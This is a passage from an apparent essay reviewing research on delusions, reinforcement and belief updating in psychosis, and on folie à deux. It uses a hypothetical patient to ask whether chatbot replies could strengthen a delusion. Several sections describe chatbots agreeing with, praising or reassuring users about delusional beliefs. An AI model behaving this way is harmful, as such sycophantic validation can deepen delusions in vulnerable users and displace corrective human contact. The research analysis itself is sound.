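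In *Reducing Delusional Speech in Chronic, Paranoid Schizophrenics*, Liberman, Teigen and colleagues (1973) used company as the main reward for rational talk. Their four patients had been in hospital for an average of 17 years. Each had four ten-minute interviews a day, in which the researchers timed how long the patient talked before saying something delusional. In the evening, each patient also had a half-hour chat with a nurse-therapist, with coffee, snacks and cigarettes. After a period of observation, the researchers started ending interviews as soon as delusional talk began, and made patients earn minutes of the evening chat by talking rationally during the day.

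Rational talk increased by 200% to 600%, so patients lasted three to seven times as long as before. The researchers introduced the changes for one patient at a time, and each patient improved when the changes reached them, so coincidence is unlikely. But because both changes started together, the experiment cannot show whether patients talked rationally to earn the evening chat or to keep the interview going. Rational talk declined when staff directly confronted patients about their delusions, which also gave the delusions attention.

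A fifth experiment, from 1973, involved one woman with paranoid schizophrenia. She had given only delusional answers to questions about her identity, age and past, and conditioning led her to give factual ones, according to an abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts.

The five experiments involved fewer than twenty patients in total. They compared each patient's speech under different conditions, which is a sound way to show that staff changed that person's speech but gives little idea of how many other people would respond the same way. Most of the patients had also lived in institutions for years. Half an hour of company with coffee and cigarettes may be the best part of the day for someone who has spent 17 years on a ward, and the same reward might do less for a person with a fuller life. Medication is another uncertainty. *A Review of Token Economy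 Treatment Programs for Psychiatric Inpatients* found that almost all studies of these programmes ignored possible interactions with drugs.

Parts of this research would be hard to repeat today. The researchers rationed company and small comforts, and Ayllon and Haughton had nurses deliberately make a symptom more frequent. A later review, *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia*, says that token programmes should give patients access to basic amenities and avoid punishing consequences.

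### Finding out what keeps the talk going

Attention may change a patient's speech even if it was not sustaining that speech beforehand. Researchers can test whether it was with a functional analysis, in which they vary the consequences of a behaviour to find out which ones it depends on. *Linking Descriptive and Experimental Analyses in the Treatment of Bizarre Speech* (1991) reports a functional analysis of one adult's bizarre speech, a category that includes delusional talk and other odd or irrelevant remarks.

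The researchers first observed the person's ordinary day. Bizarre speech was most common when staff had set a task and when no adult was paying attention. During tasks, staff often dropped their demands after a bizarre remark, or the person stopped working. These observations suggested that the speech might be a way to escape tasks (negative reinforcement) or to get attention (positive reinforcement).

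A tester typically separates such explanations by running several kinds of short session. In one, she reads a magazine and turns to the person only after a bizarre remark. In another, she sets a task and briefly takes it away after a bizarre remark. In a third, she sets no task and chats pleasantly whatever the person says. She alternates the sessions and counts the bizarre remarks in each. If the remarks are frequent only when they bring attention, attention is probably maintaining them. If they are frequent only when they interrupt a task, escape is the better explanation. If they are about equally frequent everywhere, even when the person is alone, they probably do not depend on a listener. The treatment then removes whichever consequence was maintaining the speech.

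*Brief Functional Analysis and Treatment of Bizarre Vocalizations in an Adult* (Wilder, Masuda and colleagues, 2001) used a short version of this method with one adult with schizophrenia, and the results suggested that attention reinforced the bizarre remarks. When the researchers withheld attention after bizarre remarks and gave it after appropriate ones, bizarre remarks decreased and appropriate ones increased. *Functional analysis and treatment of bizarre vocalizations exhibited by an adult* (Wilder, White and Yu, 2003), a replication also with one patient, again suggested that attention was the reinforcer.

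By 2004, nine studies, each with a single participant, had shown that social reinforcement could maintain bizarre speech. In *Functional Analysis and Treatment of the Bizarre Speech of Dually Diagnosed Adults*, Lancaster, LeBlanc and colleagues (2004) suspected a selection bias, because staff may be especially likely to refer patients whose odd remarks already get a strong reaction. They therefore included people whom nobody had referred for bizarre speech, all with an intellectual disability as well as a psychiatric disorder. Attention maintained the bizarre speech of two participants, but the others' did not depend on social consequences.

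Escape from demands can also reinforce bizarre speech. In *Functional Analysis and Treatment of Bizarre Speech*, Mace, Webb and colleagues (1988) studied a 29-year-old woman with schizophrenia and a mild intellectual disability. Her bizarre speech was most frequent when staff made demands, and least frequent in one-to-one conversation where appropriate remarks earned attention.

Speech that does not depend on other people may bring its own reward. Owen might mutter about the couple upstairs while alone in his kitchen because talking drowns out the clicking. Research on developmental disabilities usually finds that repetitive movements and sounds are rewarding in themselves. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* cites an estimate that over 90% of published functional analyses of such behaviour found this. Repetitive sounds are only distantly comparable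 to a story about the neighbours, but people with psychosis clearly differ in how much their talk depends on a listener. If Owen's talk does not depend on one, a chatbot's attention would not make him talk about the microphone more.

### Voicing a delusion and believing it

The hospital experiments measured speech, and there are good reasons to doubt that the patients' beliefs changed too. Wincze and colleagues found little sign that the effects of tokens and feedback spread beyond the setting where they were used. Liberman and colleagues saw a modest improvement carry over from the daytime interviews to the evening chats, but none on the ward. If the patients had stopped believing their delusions, they would probably have talked about them less everywhere. More likely, they learned where delusional talk would have unwelcome consequences. The exception is the woman in the 1988 study, whose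 improvement extended to her interactions with care staff.

There is also little evidence on whether the changes lasted. Three of Liberman's four patients kept their gains when he halved the reward, but halving it is an easier test than removing it. The review of token programmes found that studies of preparing patients for life outside hospital lacked systematic follow-up.

Later researchers measured conviction separately. Chadwick describes a 1979 study in which Hole, Rush and Beck repeatedly interviewed eight patients and asked them to rate their conviction. Two patients became much less preoccupied with their delusions without becoming less sure of them. One had been spending 16 hours a day gathering evidence for lawsuits against the government, which he blamed for his nervous breakdown. Two weeks after the study ended, he had decided not to pursue several of them because they were a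 "waste of time", but his conviction was still 100%. In a later study of nine patients, some became less convinced without becoming less preoccupied. How much someone talks about a delusion is therefore a poor guide to how firmly they believe it.

Chadwick also criticises early behavioural theorists who saw that rewards could change psychotic speech and inferred that rewards had produced it. The success of a treatment does not show how a condition began. Ayllon and Haughton's nurses changed how often their patient called herself a queen, but she had the delusion before they started.

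Talking more could still affect belief indirectly. Each time Owen mentions the microphone to a chatbot, he gets another reply, which may contain a reason to believe in it or to doubt it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, reasons and evidence produced most of the change in belief. Attention might keep Owen talking while the content of the replies changes how strongly he believes, but the hospital experiments tested only the effect of attention on delusional talk.

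### Relief, checking and reassurance

Negative reinforcement is more directly relevant to belief, because it can stop people from discovering that they are wrong. Daniel Freeman, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues have studied the precautions that people with persecutory delusions take, known as safety behaviours, such as staying at home, avoiding eye contact or watching the street. A precaution reduces the person's fear, so they repeat it. When no attack comes, they credit the precaution and never find out whether they would have been safe without it.

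Patients seldom test their delusions on purpose. In the 1979 study, only two of the eight did so, and only after they had begun to doubt. One of them believed the police were trying to kill her, and became less sure when she saw a policeman and nothing bad happened. But a test does not always weaken the belief. Another patient, who believed he was telepathic, could not identify a word the interviewer was thinking of and blamed interference from the devil.

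A 2016 experiment by Freeman's group tested how safety behaviours, meaning patients' usual defences, affect conviction. Thirty patients with persecutory delusions entered virtual-reality scenes containing other people, such as an underground train. Some practised dropping their defences, while the others just spent time in the scenes. Conviction fell by about 22 percentage points more among those who dropped their defences. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few patients, but unlike the hospital experiments, which measured talk, this one measured belief.

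Asking for reassurance can work the same way as watching the street. Suppose Owen now also thinks the couple are following him, and on each night off he asks a chatbot about it forty times. At ten in the evening he hears footsteps outside, and his fear rises to 8 out of 10. He asks the chatbot, which replies within seconds that footsteps near a block of flats are normal, and his fear drops to 4. A few minutes later he realises that the chatbot cannot see the street. His fear climbs back to 7 and he asks again. At one question every ten minutes, he asks the fortieth at about half past four in the morning.

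The relief reinforces Owen's asking. It comes at once, while the lost sleep comes later and so has less effect on what he learns. This can happen even if all forty replies are sensible and contradict the delusion. Owen never goes long enough without an answer to notice that his fear fades by itself and that nobody comes to the door. His sister would probably lose patience after the fourth or fifth question, which would force him to wait. If an occasional reply advised him to vary his route home just in case, the relief would become intermittent, and the habit might be harder to break. That advice would also give him a new reason to believe that someone is following him.

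Relief of this kind better explains why a conviction might stay at 95% than why it might rise from 30%. Someone who still has doubts may also ask a question to learn the answer. At 30%, Owen might ask once, accept the reply and go to bed.

### When a chatbot answers everything

A chatbot's replies meet several of the conditions for strong reinforcement because they arrive within seconds, follow every message and address whatever the user has just raised. But the nurses in the 1964 experiment responded when their patient called herself a queen and ignored her other conversation, whereas a chatbot answers questions about cooking rice as reliably as questions about the microphone. Critics can fairly object that attention given to everything does not selectively reinforce delusional talk. It should make Owen use the chatbot more, but it gives him no reason to spend a larger share of that time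 talking about the microphone.

One of the functional analyses even suggests that indiscriminate attention could help. Lancaster and colleagues treated the two participants whose bizarre speech depended on attention by giving them attention regardless of what they said or whether they spoke at all. Their bizarre speech decreased, since they no longer needed odd remarks to get a response. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a chatbot usually responds only when the user writes something.

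The objection also holds only if the replies are equally rewarding. If a question about rice gets three plain lines and talk about the microphone gets a long, warm reply ending in a question, the chatbot reinforces talk about the microphone more, even though it answers both. Researchers could check this by comparing the replies the same user gets on different topics.

Other listeners also respond selectively to delusional talk. *Intent to Understand the Meaning of Psychotic Symptoms During Patient-Psychiatrist Interactions* describes a consultation in which a patient asked, "Why don't people believe me when I say I'm God?" The psychiatrist replied, "What should I say now?" Many psychiatrists learn in training to avoid discussing delusions, for fear of accidentally colluding with the patient. Friends and relatives may change the subject as well. If only the chatbot responds when Owen talks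 about the microphone, he has a reason to save the subject for it, much as the hospital patients adjusted their talk to the setting. His delusional talk could then move to the chatbot without becoming more frequent overall, and his sister, who hears less of it, might think he is getting better.

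## How people with psychosis learn from evidence and from other people

The hospital experiments showed that attention can change how often a patient talks about a delusion, but they revealed little about how firmly the patient believes it. There is reason to think that replies cannot change conviction at all, because clinicians recognise a delusion partly by its persistence despite what other people say. Owen kept his belief after his sister opened the wall and showed him the pipe, so what a chatbot says about the pipe ought to matter even less.

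Psychiatrists call the resistance of delusions to contrary evidence incorrigibility. Daniel Freeman's group asked 100 patients with delusions whether anything else could explain their experiences. Seventy-six could think of no alternative, 21 thought of one and three thought of two (described in Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012, *Belief Revision and Delusions*).

But the definition of a delusion mentions only evidence against the belief, so someone who dismisses every objection may still welcome evidence that supports it. The definition also describes a belief that is already fixed, and Owen was only 30% convinced in March. Whether a chatbot's replies could have raised his conviction then, or could keep it high now, depends on how people with psychosis learn. Psychologists have studied this mostly through tasks using beads, pictures or quiz questions, and through games played for small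 sums of money.

### Why neutral events come to need an explanation

In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that delusions arise from a fault in salience, the quality that makes something grab a person's attention and guide their thinking. As *A Visual Metaphor Describing Neural Dynamics in Schizophrenia* summarises his account, the chemical messenger dopamine normally helps the brain mark events as important. When dopamine activity is too high, the brain also marks events of little or no importance. The person notices these events, feels that they matter and looks for a reason, and the delusion is the explanation they arrive at.

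*Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild symptoms might wonder whether it is a sign, while a person with active psychosis may be convinced it is a warning that someone is monitoring their messages. *Aberrant salience relationship with first rank symptoms* connects the early stage of psychosis with what the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers called "delusional atmosphere", an uneasy period in which everything seems subtly changed and full of meaning.

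On this account, the pipe clicks in many flats, but only Owen feels the clicking is important. His sister's explanation covers the noise but not the feeling, while a microphone would explain both, which may be why her demonstration failed. A chatbot would not have caused the feeling, but it could influence which explanation he settles on, and someone who badly needs an explanation may be unusually open to suggestions.

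Kapur's theory also implies a limit to how much a chatbot could later strengthen Owen's delusion. As long as neutral events keep feeling significant to him, he takes each creak or parked van as new evidence, and he might stay convinced without talking to anyone.

### Learning from surprise

Other theories start from prediction error, the difference between what a person expected and what they then observe. The simplest rule for learning from it is:

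new belief = old belief + learning rate × (evidence − old belief)

The part in brackets is the error, and the learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error by which the person's conviction changes. Suppose Owen's conviction is 30% and he reads a message that treats the microphone as certain, which counts as evidence of 100%. The error is 70 points, so with a learning rate of 0.2 his conviction rises by 14 points to 44%, and with a rate of 0.5 it rises to 65%. A message that rules the microphone out counts as 0% and, at a rate of 0.2, lowers his conviction from 30% to 24%.

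A good learner uses a high learning rate when new information is reliable and a low one when it is mostly noise. Schuster (2024) describes this using two weights that add up to 1, one for the existing belief and one for the new information. A more certain belief gets more weight, which leaves less for the new information.

Prediction-error theories hold that psychosis disturbs the balance between existing beliefs and new evidence, but experimental results conflict on the direction. The review *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring* notes evidence both that existing beliefs carry too little weight and that they carry too much. *Computational mechanisms of belief updating in relation to psychotic-like experiences* found that members of the public with many psychotic-like experiences changed their beliefs too little when evidence contradicted them. *Altered Perception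 of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* points to unstable beliefs instead. In that study, 18 first-episode patients, 19 people at high risk of psychosis and 19 healthy volunteers played a game in which an adviser's intentions changed over time. The patients and the high-risk group adapted less well to periods of greater and lesser change, and the patients' choices fitted a model in which the world seems more changeable than it is.

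Both patterns could be right if people learn fast while a delusion is forming and slowly once it has settled. These experiments compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so they cannot show whether learning slows. The basic learning rule is also no particular reason to fear chatbots. Under that rule, agreement and disagreement affect beliefs in the same way, so a fast learner would be as easy to talk out of a belief as into one.

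### Deciding after two beads

The best-known evidence of hasty learning comes from the beads task. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* describes a version in which one jar holds 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and another holds the reverse. The researcher chooses a jar out of sight and shows beads from it one at a time until the participant is certain which jar it is. Researchers call deciding after one or two beads "jumping to conclusions".

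If the two jars are equally likely at the start and the first two beads are both black, the probability that they came from the mostly black jar is:

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97%

Stopping there is reasonable. Healthy people usually ask for more beads, according to *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, so they look overcautious on this version. In a harder version, the jars hold 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other. After two black beads, the probability that they came from the mostly black jar is 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, so someone who stops then will be wrong almost a third of the time.

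In a meta-analysis of such experiments summarised in *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, people with psychosis asked for fewer beads than healthy people and more often decided after one or two. People with delusions were also hastier than people who had psychosis without delusions. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* reviews several meta-analyses and describes the link between haste and psychosis as clear, but the link with delusions as mostly weak. The haste also appears in patients whose symptoms have subsided, in people at high risk of psychosis and in patients' close relatives, so it looks more like a lasting tendency than an effect of a current delusion.

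Haste in reaching decisions does not seem to increase steadily with delusion-like beliefs. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) compared 28 patients with delusions, 35 healthy people prone to delusion-like ideas and 32 healthy people who were not. The patients decided sooner than both other groups on the easy and hard versions of the task. The delusion-prone group decided no sooner than the other healthy group, and on the easy version it decided later.

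*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) lists jumping to conclusions among the reasons people with psychosis may be at greater risk from chatbots. Someone with this tendency might be convinced by two supportive replies when another person would want twenty. But people who decide quickly may also change their minds quickly. Kaliuzhna and colleagues describe a beads experiment in which patients with delusions were more willing than healthy people to abandon their first choice when a bead of the other colour appeared.

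Chatbot replies also differ from beads in that each bead is new information about the jar, whereas two replies in the same conversation both draw on what Owen typed. If the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not there was a microphone, its agreement is not evidence of one, just as a black bead is not evidence about the jar if someone would have handed him a black bead from either jar. The agreement raises his conviction only if he mistakes it for evidence.

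### Absorbing support and discounting correction

Agreement can strengthen a delusion that disagreement cannot weaken only if people respond to the two differently. Some researchers think that people with delusions do, and call the tendency to give too little weight to contrary evidence a bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

In the original version of the standard test, as Kaliuzhna and colleagues describe it, the psychologists Moritz and Woodward showed patients with schizophrenia fragments of a drawing that gradually became complete, and asked them at each stage to rate how plausible several interpretations were. A drawing of a mermaid, for example, might at first look like a fish or a seal. As the drawing filled in, the patients lowered their ratings of "fish" less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did, but they raised their ratings of "mermaid" just as much.

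*Clinical and Structural Differences in Delusions Across Diagnoses* describes the general theory as a two-sided bias, in which people favour information that supports the delusion and avoid or reject the rest. The update rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose Owen starts out 30% sure that the microphone exists, and a chatbot alternates between replies that fully support the belief and replies that rule it out. With a learning rate of 0.2 for both kinds, he is 43% sure after ten replies. With a rate of 0.3 for support and 0.05 for correction, he is 78% sure. The rates are invented, but they illustrate that someone with a strong enough bias could become surer after a balanced conversation. A balanced book could have the same effect, but a chatbot adds to the danger by supplying more support and fitting it more closely to his story.

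*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that inflexible belief has a medium-to-large association with delusional conviction and only small associations with how preoccupied or distressed patients are. The association with conviction is partly to be expected, since a person who is completely sure of something will usually be slow to revise it. It does not establish whether the inflexibility or the conviction comes first.

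People with this bias may not be avoiding contrary evidence. *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* (Zhao, Deng and Cannon, 2024) studied people with milder traits resembling the delusions and unusual perceptions of psychosis. Participants interpreted pictures of social situations and could skip the later, clearer versions. Those with more of these traits looked for information as much as others but were worse at revising their interpretations. If Owen is similar, he would read the paragraph about pipes to the end and still give it too little weight.

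Other findings complicate the prediction that patients are swayed by agreement. The review *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a picture experiment that included 43 patients with delusions. Those with severe current delusions gave higher ratings than other participants to interpretations that the evidence had ruled out, and lower ratings to those it had confirmed. They made poor use of both confirming and disconfirming evidence, which would also weaken the effect of a supportive reply. Kaliuzhna and colleagues add that participants had to keep up to nine interpretations in mind, so some of the apparent bias may be difficulty with attention.

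The picture task is also an imperfect model of an agreeable chatbot. Such a chatbot supports what Owen already thinks, while the task's confirming evidence supports the correct answer, which participants often did not favour at first. Nobody in these experiments received praise or agreement for a belief of their own.

### Less reward from a cooperative partner

Experiments on trust suggest that a chatbot's friendliness might have little effect on people with psychosis. In the trust game, an investor receives, say, €10 and decides how much to give to a partner. The researchers triple the gift, and the partner returns as much as they like. If the investor gives €4, the partner has €12 and could return €6, leaving both better off, or keep everything. The first investment measures how much the investor trusts a stranger, and later rounds show whether the investor learns from the partner's behaviour.

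In *To trust or not to trust* (2012), patients with psychosis and their healthy relatives both began with less trust than healthy volunteers, a difference partly related to lower general intelligence. The relatives adjusted their trust when they learned that a partner was trustworthy or saw how the partner behaved, but the patients did not adjust in either case. *Trust versus paranoia* (2013) examined the brain activity of 20 patients and 20 healthy people as they learned what a cooperative or deceptive partner had returned. When the partner cooperated, the caudate nucleus, a region involved in reward, responded less in the patients than in the healthy people, and least in the most paranoid patients. When the partner was deceptive, the response was about the same in both groups.

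A later experiment, *Neural, behavioural and real-life correlates of social context sensitivity*, again found that patients with schizophrenia did not invest more after a partner had treated them well. Positive or negative information about the partner beforehand also made no difference to them. Findings from trust games have been inconsistent across the field, which is why Prasannakumar, Kumar and Rao (2023) did a meta-analysis of them.

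If kindness is less rewarding to people with psychosis, a chatbot's warmth should influence them less than it influences other users. This is compatible with the theory that they eagerly absorb confirmation, because warmth and information are different parts of a reply. The trust game tests whether people respond to good treatment, and the picture task tests what they do with information. Owen could be indifferent to "you are very perceptive" and still take in a paragraph on how small a microphone can be.

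Agreement may also be soothing, which trust games don't measure. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks* found that paranoid people were less distressed if they assumed that others in their social network shared their belief in conspiracy theories. If a chatbot agreed with Owen about the microphone, he might feel less distressed by it, which would give him a reason to keep talking to the chatbot even if his conviction stayed the same.

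### A stranger's answer to a quiz question

Kaliuzhna and colleagues tested more directly whether patients listen to others. They asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people 35 questions about dates, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died. Participants then saw another person's answer to each question and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

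weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 1970, then reads advice suggesting 1960 and settles on 1965, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0.

Healthy people usually favour their own opinion, and in this study they gave the advice an average weight of 0.39, compared with 0.54 for the patients. The patients adopted the other person's answer outright 45% of the time, compared with 28% for the healthy group. Both groups began with similar accuracy and confidence, so a lack of knowledge or confidence does not explain the difference. Following the advice was also sensible, because it was on average about 17 years closer to the truth than their own first guesses.

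The patients with more severe delusions gave the advice more weight, whereas a general inability to revise beliefs would have led them to give it less. Kaliuzhna and colleagues suggest that the patients may give too much weight to information that is immediately available. They may also find it harder to separate their own thoughts from other people's, and so mistake the advice for something they already knew. Either tendency would matter in a chatbot conversation, where the latest reply is always on the screen and often restates the user's own ideas more fluently.

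However, the questions were trivia, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died, with no bearing on anyone's sense of safety, and both groups rated their initial confidence at only about 2 out of 5. When people were confident in their answers, both groups mostly ignored the advice. Patients gave it an average weight of 0.24 and healthy people 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance with only 15 and 17 people. Kaliuzhna and colleagues doubt that advice would affect a delusion at all, because patients do not give way when others challenge one. That is a reasonable guess about advice that contradicts a delusion, but the study did not test advice that supports one.

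### Is paranoia about people or about uncertainty?

Delusions are very often about other people spying, conspiring, sending messages or falling in love. In *Derationalizing Delusions* (2021), Vaughan Bell, Nichola Raihani and Sam Wilkinson argued that theories that explain delusions as faulty individual reasoning miss this. They attributed delusions to changes in the abilities people use to form alliances and detect threats from others. If they are right, a chatbot's reply should affect Owen differently depending on whether he sees the chatbot as an ally, an enemy or a tool.

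Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, proposed a more general fault that can appear even when no other person is involved. In their game, people choose between three decks of cards, and the best deck changes without warning. Paranoid people tend to abandon a deck even after it has paid out, as though they expect the rules to change at any moment. Later experiments replaced the decks with pictures of other players. In *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks*, whether people played with cards (831 people) or avatars (707 people) had no effect on how they updated their beliefs. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* also found no difference between social and non-social versions.

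However, an avatar that behaves exactly like a deck of cards may not feel much like a person. In games where a partner decides how fairly to share money, participants can suspect the partner of meaning harm. Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, found that people with paranoid beliefs learned less about their partners in such a game. In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, 693 people played both a card game and a sharing game. More paranoid participants were less sure how their partner would behave and more rigid in assuming that the partner meant harm, but they also stuck with poor cards. The results suggest a general uncertainty that affects learning about people as well as things. In 2025, Philip Corlett's group and a group that included Bell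 were still exchanging papers about whether paranoia needs a specifically social explanation.

This research may apply better to Owen than to many of the users in the press reports, whose beliefs more often concerned hidden truths, conscious machines or romance. In *Relationships between cognitive biases, decision-making, and delusions*, paranoia was associated with expecting instability and making poor use of evidence, while other delusional themes were most strongly associated with a self-reported habit of jumping to conclusions. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* also links different kinds of belief to different learning problems. Someone who thinks he has discovered a new law of physics might therefore be more open to a chatbot's praise than Owen, who suspects everyone.

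### A person or a source of information

Griffin, Vasilichi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Impact of Social and Non-social Cues on Decision-making*, tested whether the apparent source of a hint affects people's choices. Participants chose between a blue and a green option, either of which might bring a reward. A red frame around one option served as a hint, reliable in some phases and misleading in others. In one session of 120 choices, the researchers told participants that the frame showed what earlier players had chosen. In the other, they said a computerised roulette wheel had produced it.

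The hint influenced the 14 healthy participants more when they thought it came from people, and the 14 first-episode patients more when they thought it came from the computer. The source made no difference for the 12 people at high risk. Overall, the hint influenced both clinical groups more than the healthy group, and it influenced the first-episode patients most.

If this holds for chatbots, people with early psychosis might be more open to a machine's suggestions than to their relatives', which could help explain why Owen would believe a chatbot and not his sister. But the groups were very small, and they did not differ in how often they followed the hint. Differences appeared only after a statistical model separated the pull of the hint from what participants had learned about its value. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a review, also describes an experiment that points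 the other way. Patients with schizophrenia had to combine information from a deck of cards with the direction of a face's gaze, and they relied more on the face.

A chatbot is a computer that talks like a person, and some users respond to it more as a computer, others more as a person. Hudon and Stip point out that psychosis can disturb, in opposite ways, the ability to work out what others think and feel. Some patients infer too little, while others see intentions everywhere and may readily attribute understanding to software. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reports the case of a 19-year-old in his first episode of psychosis who described his chatbot as "the only person that understands me".

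However, a chatbot's influence over beliefs may come from seeming intelligent rather than from seeming like a person. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which how intelligent people thought a chatbot was predicted changes in their beliefs better than how conscious they thought it was. This counts somewhat against Østergaard's first explanation, which depended on the feeling that somebody is there. It also suggests that the trust-game results may not carry over to chatbots. A patient who distrusts people might still trust something he consults like an encyclopedia, while a patient who believes that an intelligence agency operates the chatbot may distrust it more than he would any stranger.

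### Early and late in the illness

The stage of illness could explain why patients are unresponsive in some experiments and easily influenced in others. Kaliuzhna and colleagues mention a later picture experiment by Woodward's group in which patients with schizophrenia revised weakly held false beliefs quite readily, and the bias against contrary evidence appeared only with strongly held ones. Someone with an attenuated delusion should therefore respond both to chatbot replies that support it and to replies that challenge it.

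*Learning to trust* (Lemmers-Jansen, Fett and colleagues, 2018) looked for such a difference in the trust game. The study compared 22 first-episode patients, on average about six months after diagnosis, with 17 people at high risk and 43 healthy people. Both clinical groups began with less trust than the healthy group. With a cooperative partner, however, all three groups invested more as the game went on. The first-episode patients' investments rose faster than the healthy group's, partly because they started lower and many healthy participants were already investing the maximum. Patients with the most severe loss of motivation and emotional expression hardly responded.

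When their partner was unfair, the first-episode patients reduced their investments more slowly than the others did. If the same is true of conversation, they could come to trust a friendly chatbot and keep much of that trust after it gave them bad advice. Both partners in the game were computer programs, although all but eight participants believed they were playing against people. The experiment therefore shows that a program's responses can build trust in people with early psychosis, at least when they think it is a person.

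*A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* reports that patients with early psychosis came to trust a cooperative partner about as much as healthy people did, while patients with chronic psychosis continued to invest less.

But these studies compared separate groups of patients. People who are still ill after ten years are those who did not recover, and they may have responded differently to others from the beginning. The groups also differ in medication and years of isolation. Most people in the high-risk groups never develop psychosis. In the 2018 study, only one of the 15 whom the researchers could follow up had developed it about a year later. Results from such groups therefore apply to Owen in March only if he resembles the majority who stay well.

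The update rule gives a separate reason to expect stage to matter. At a learning rate of 0.2, a fully supportive reply raises a conviction of 30% by 14 points but a conviction of 95% by only one. A fully contradictory reply would lower the 95% conviction by 19 points at the same rate, and by nearly five even at a rate of 0.05. By June, agreement can therefore add almost nothing to Owen's conviction. If the chatbot still affects it, the larger effect would come from Owen asking the chatbot instead of his sister, and so no longer hearing his belief contradicted.

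## Companionship, isolation and shared delusions

The argument's third premise is that replies have more influence when they come from a trusted companion and few other people are around. Psychiatrists have known this combination of trust and isolation since the nineteenth century, in pairs of people who share a delusion.

### Madness for two

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described patients who seemed to have adopted a delusion from someone close to them. They called this *folie à deux*, "madness for two". The case report *Folie a Deux* lists the three conditions they gave for it to occur. A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is fairly plausible because it draws on experiences, hopes and fears they share.

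Psychiatrists now call the person who first develops the delusion the "primary" and the person who adopts it the "secondary". If Owen's sister lost her job, moved into his flat, saw nobody else for months and came to believe in the microphone, he would be the primary and she the secondary. *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement* (Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz, 2021) describes a Spanish family with a similar belief. A 47-year-old woman and her husband came to an emergency room, both convinced that their neighbours were watching them and meant them harm. They said that two of their children believed it too, but only the woman heard voices.

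For several decades, shared delusion had its own diagnosis, called "shared psychotic disorder" in the American DSM and "induced delusional disorder" in the World Health Organization's ICD. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 kept it as a separate category. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* gives a reported frequency of 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, but adds that doctors may miss cases because they can treat the person who first had the delusion without learning that someone at home shares it.

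### What the published cases can establish

Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, found 42 sufficiently detailed cases published between 1993 and 2005 and compared them with an earlier review of 61 cases going back to 1942. A close relationship is the most consistent feature. The 42 pairs were 22 couples, 11 pairs of siblings (five of them twins), eight pairs of parent and child, and one pair of friends. The case reports described social isolation in 27 of the 42 pairs (64%), compared with 84% in the earlier review.

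These numbers support the premise less strongly than they appear to, because isolation was part of the original definition. A doctor who learned that shared delusions occur in secluded households would be more likely to recognise one there, and to mention the seclusion when writing it up. The reviews also have no comparison group. Many people live alone with a deluded husband or sister and never come to share the delusion, but they don't become the subject of case reports. Isolation can also result from the delusion, since a couple who think the neighbours are spying on them will probably stop inviting people round.

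Many secondaries were also vulnerable. Twelve of the 42 had another psychiatric diagnosis, schizophrenia in six cases. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the primary may only have set the timing of an illness that these people would have developed anyway. That could explain why a secondary became psychotic, but not why their delusion had the same content as the primary's, as it did in nearly every pair. Two sisters who fell ill independently would be unlikely to suspect the same neighbour of the same plot. The content, at least, must usually have passed between the two people or come from experiences they shared.

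Doctors traditionally separated the pair and expected the secondary to recover. If secondaries usually did, that would be good evidence that their beliefs depended on the primary's company. But Arnone and colleagues counted treatments and did not report how many people recovered. Eight secondaries were treated with separation alone, 13 had separation and medication, and 26 appear under "medication alone". These add up to more than 42, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. The same group had earlier found that separation does not always end the symptoms, and Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues write in *Folie à deux* (2005) that most patients need several treatments. How often separation alone is enough remains unknown. When a secondary starts an antipsychotic the same week she leaves home, either could explain her recovery.

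The comparison with chatbots is also difficult because case reports mostly explain how the secondary acquired a belief, whereas Owen already suspected the couple upstairs before he typed anything to the chatbot. In his conversations, the chatbot is in the secondary's position, going along with an idea that he brought. The relevant question for Owen is whether a primary becomes surer once a secondary adopts the belief, and the case reports contain little evidence on that.

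### Isolation as a cause and as a symptom

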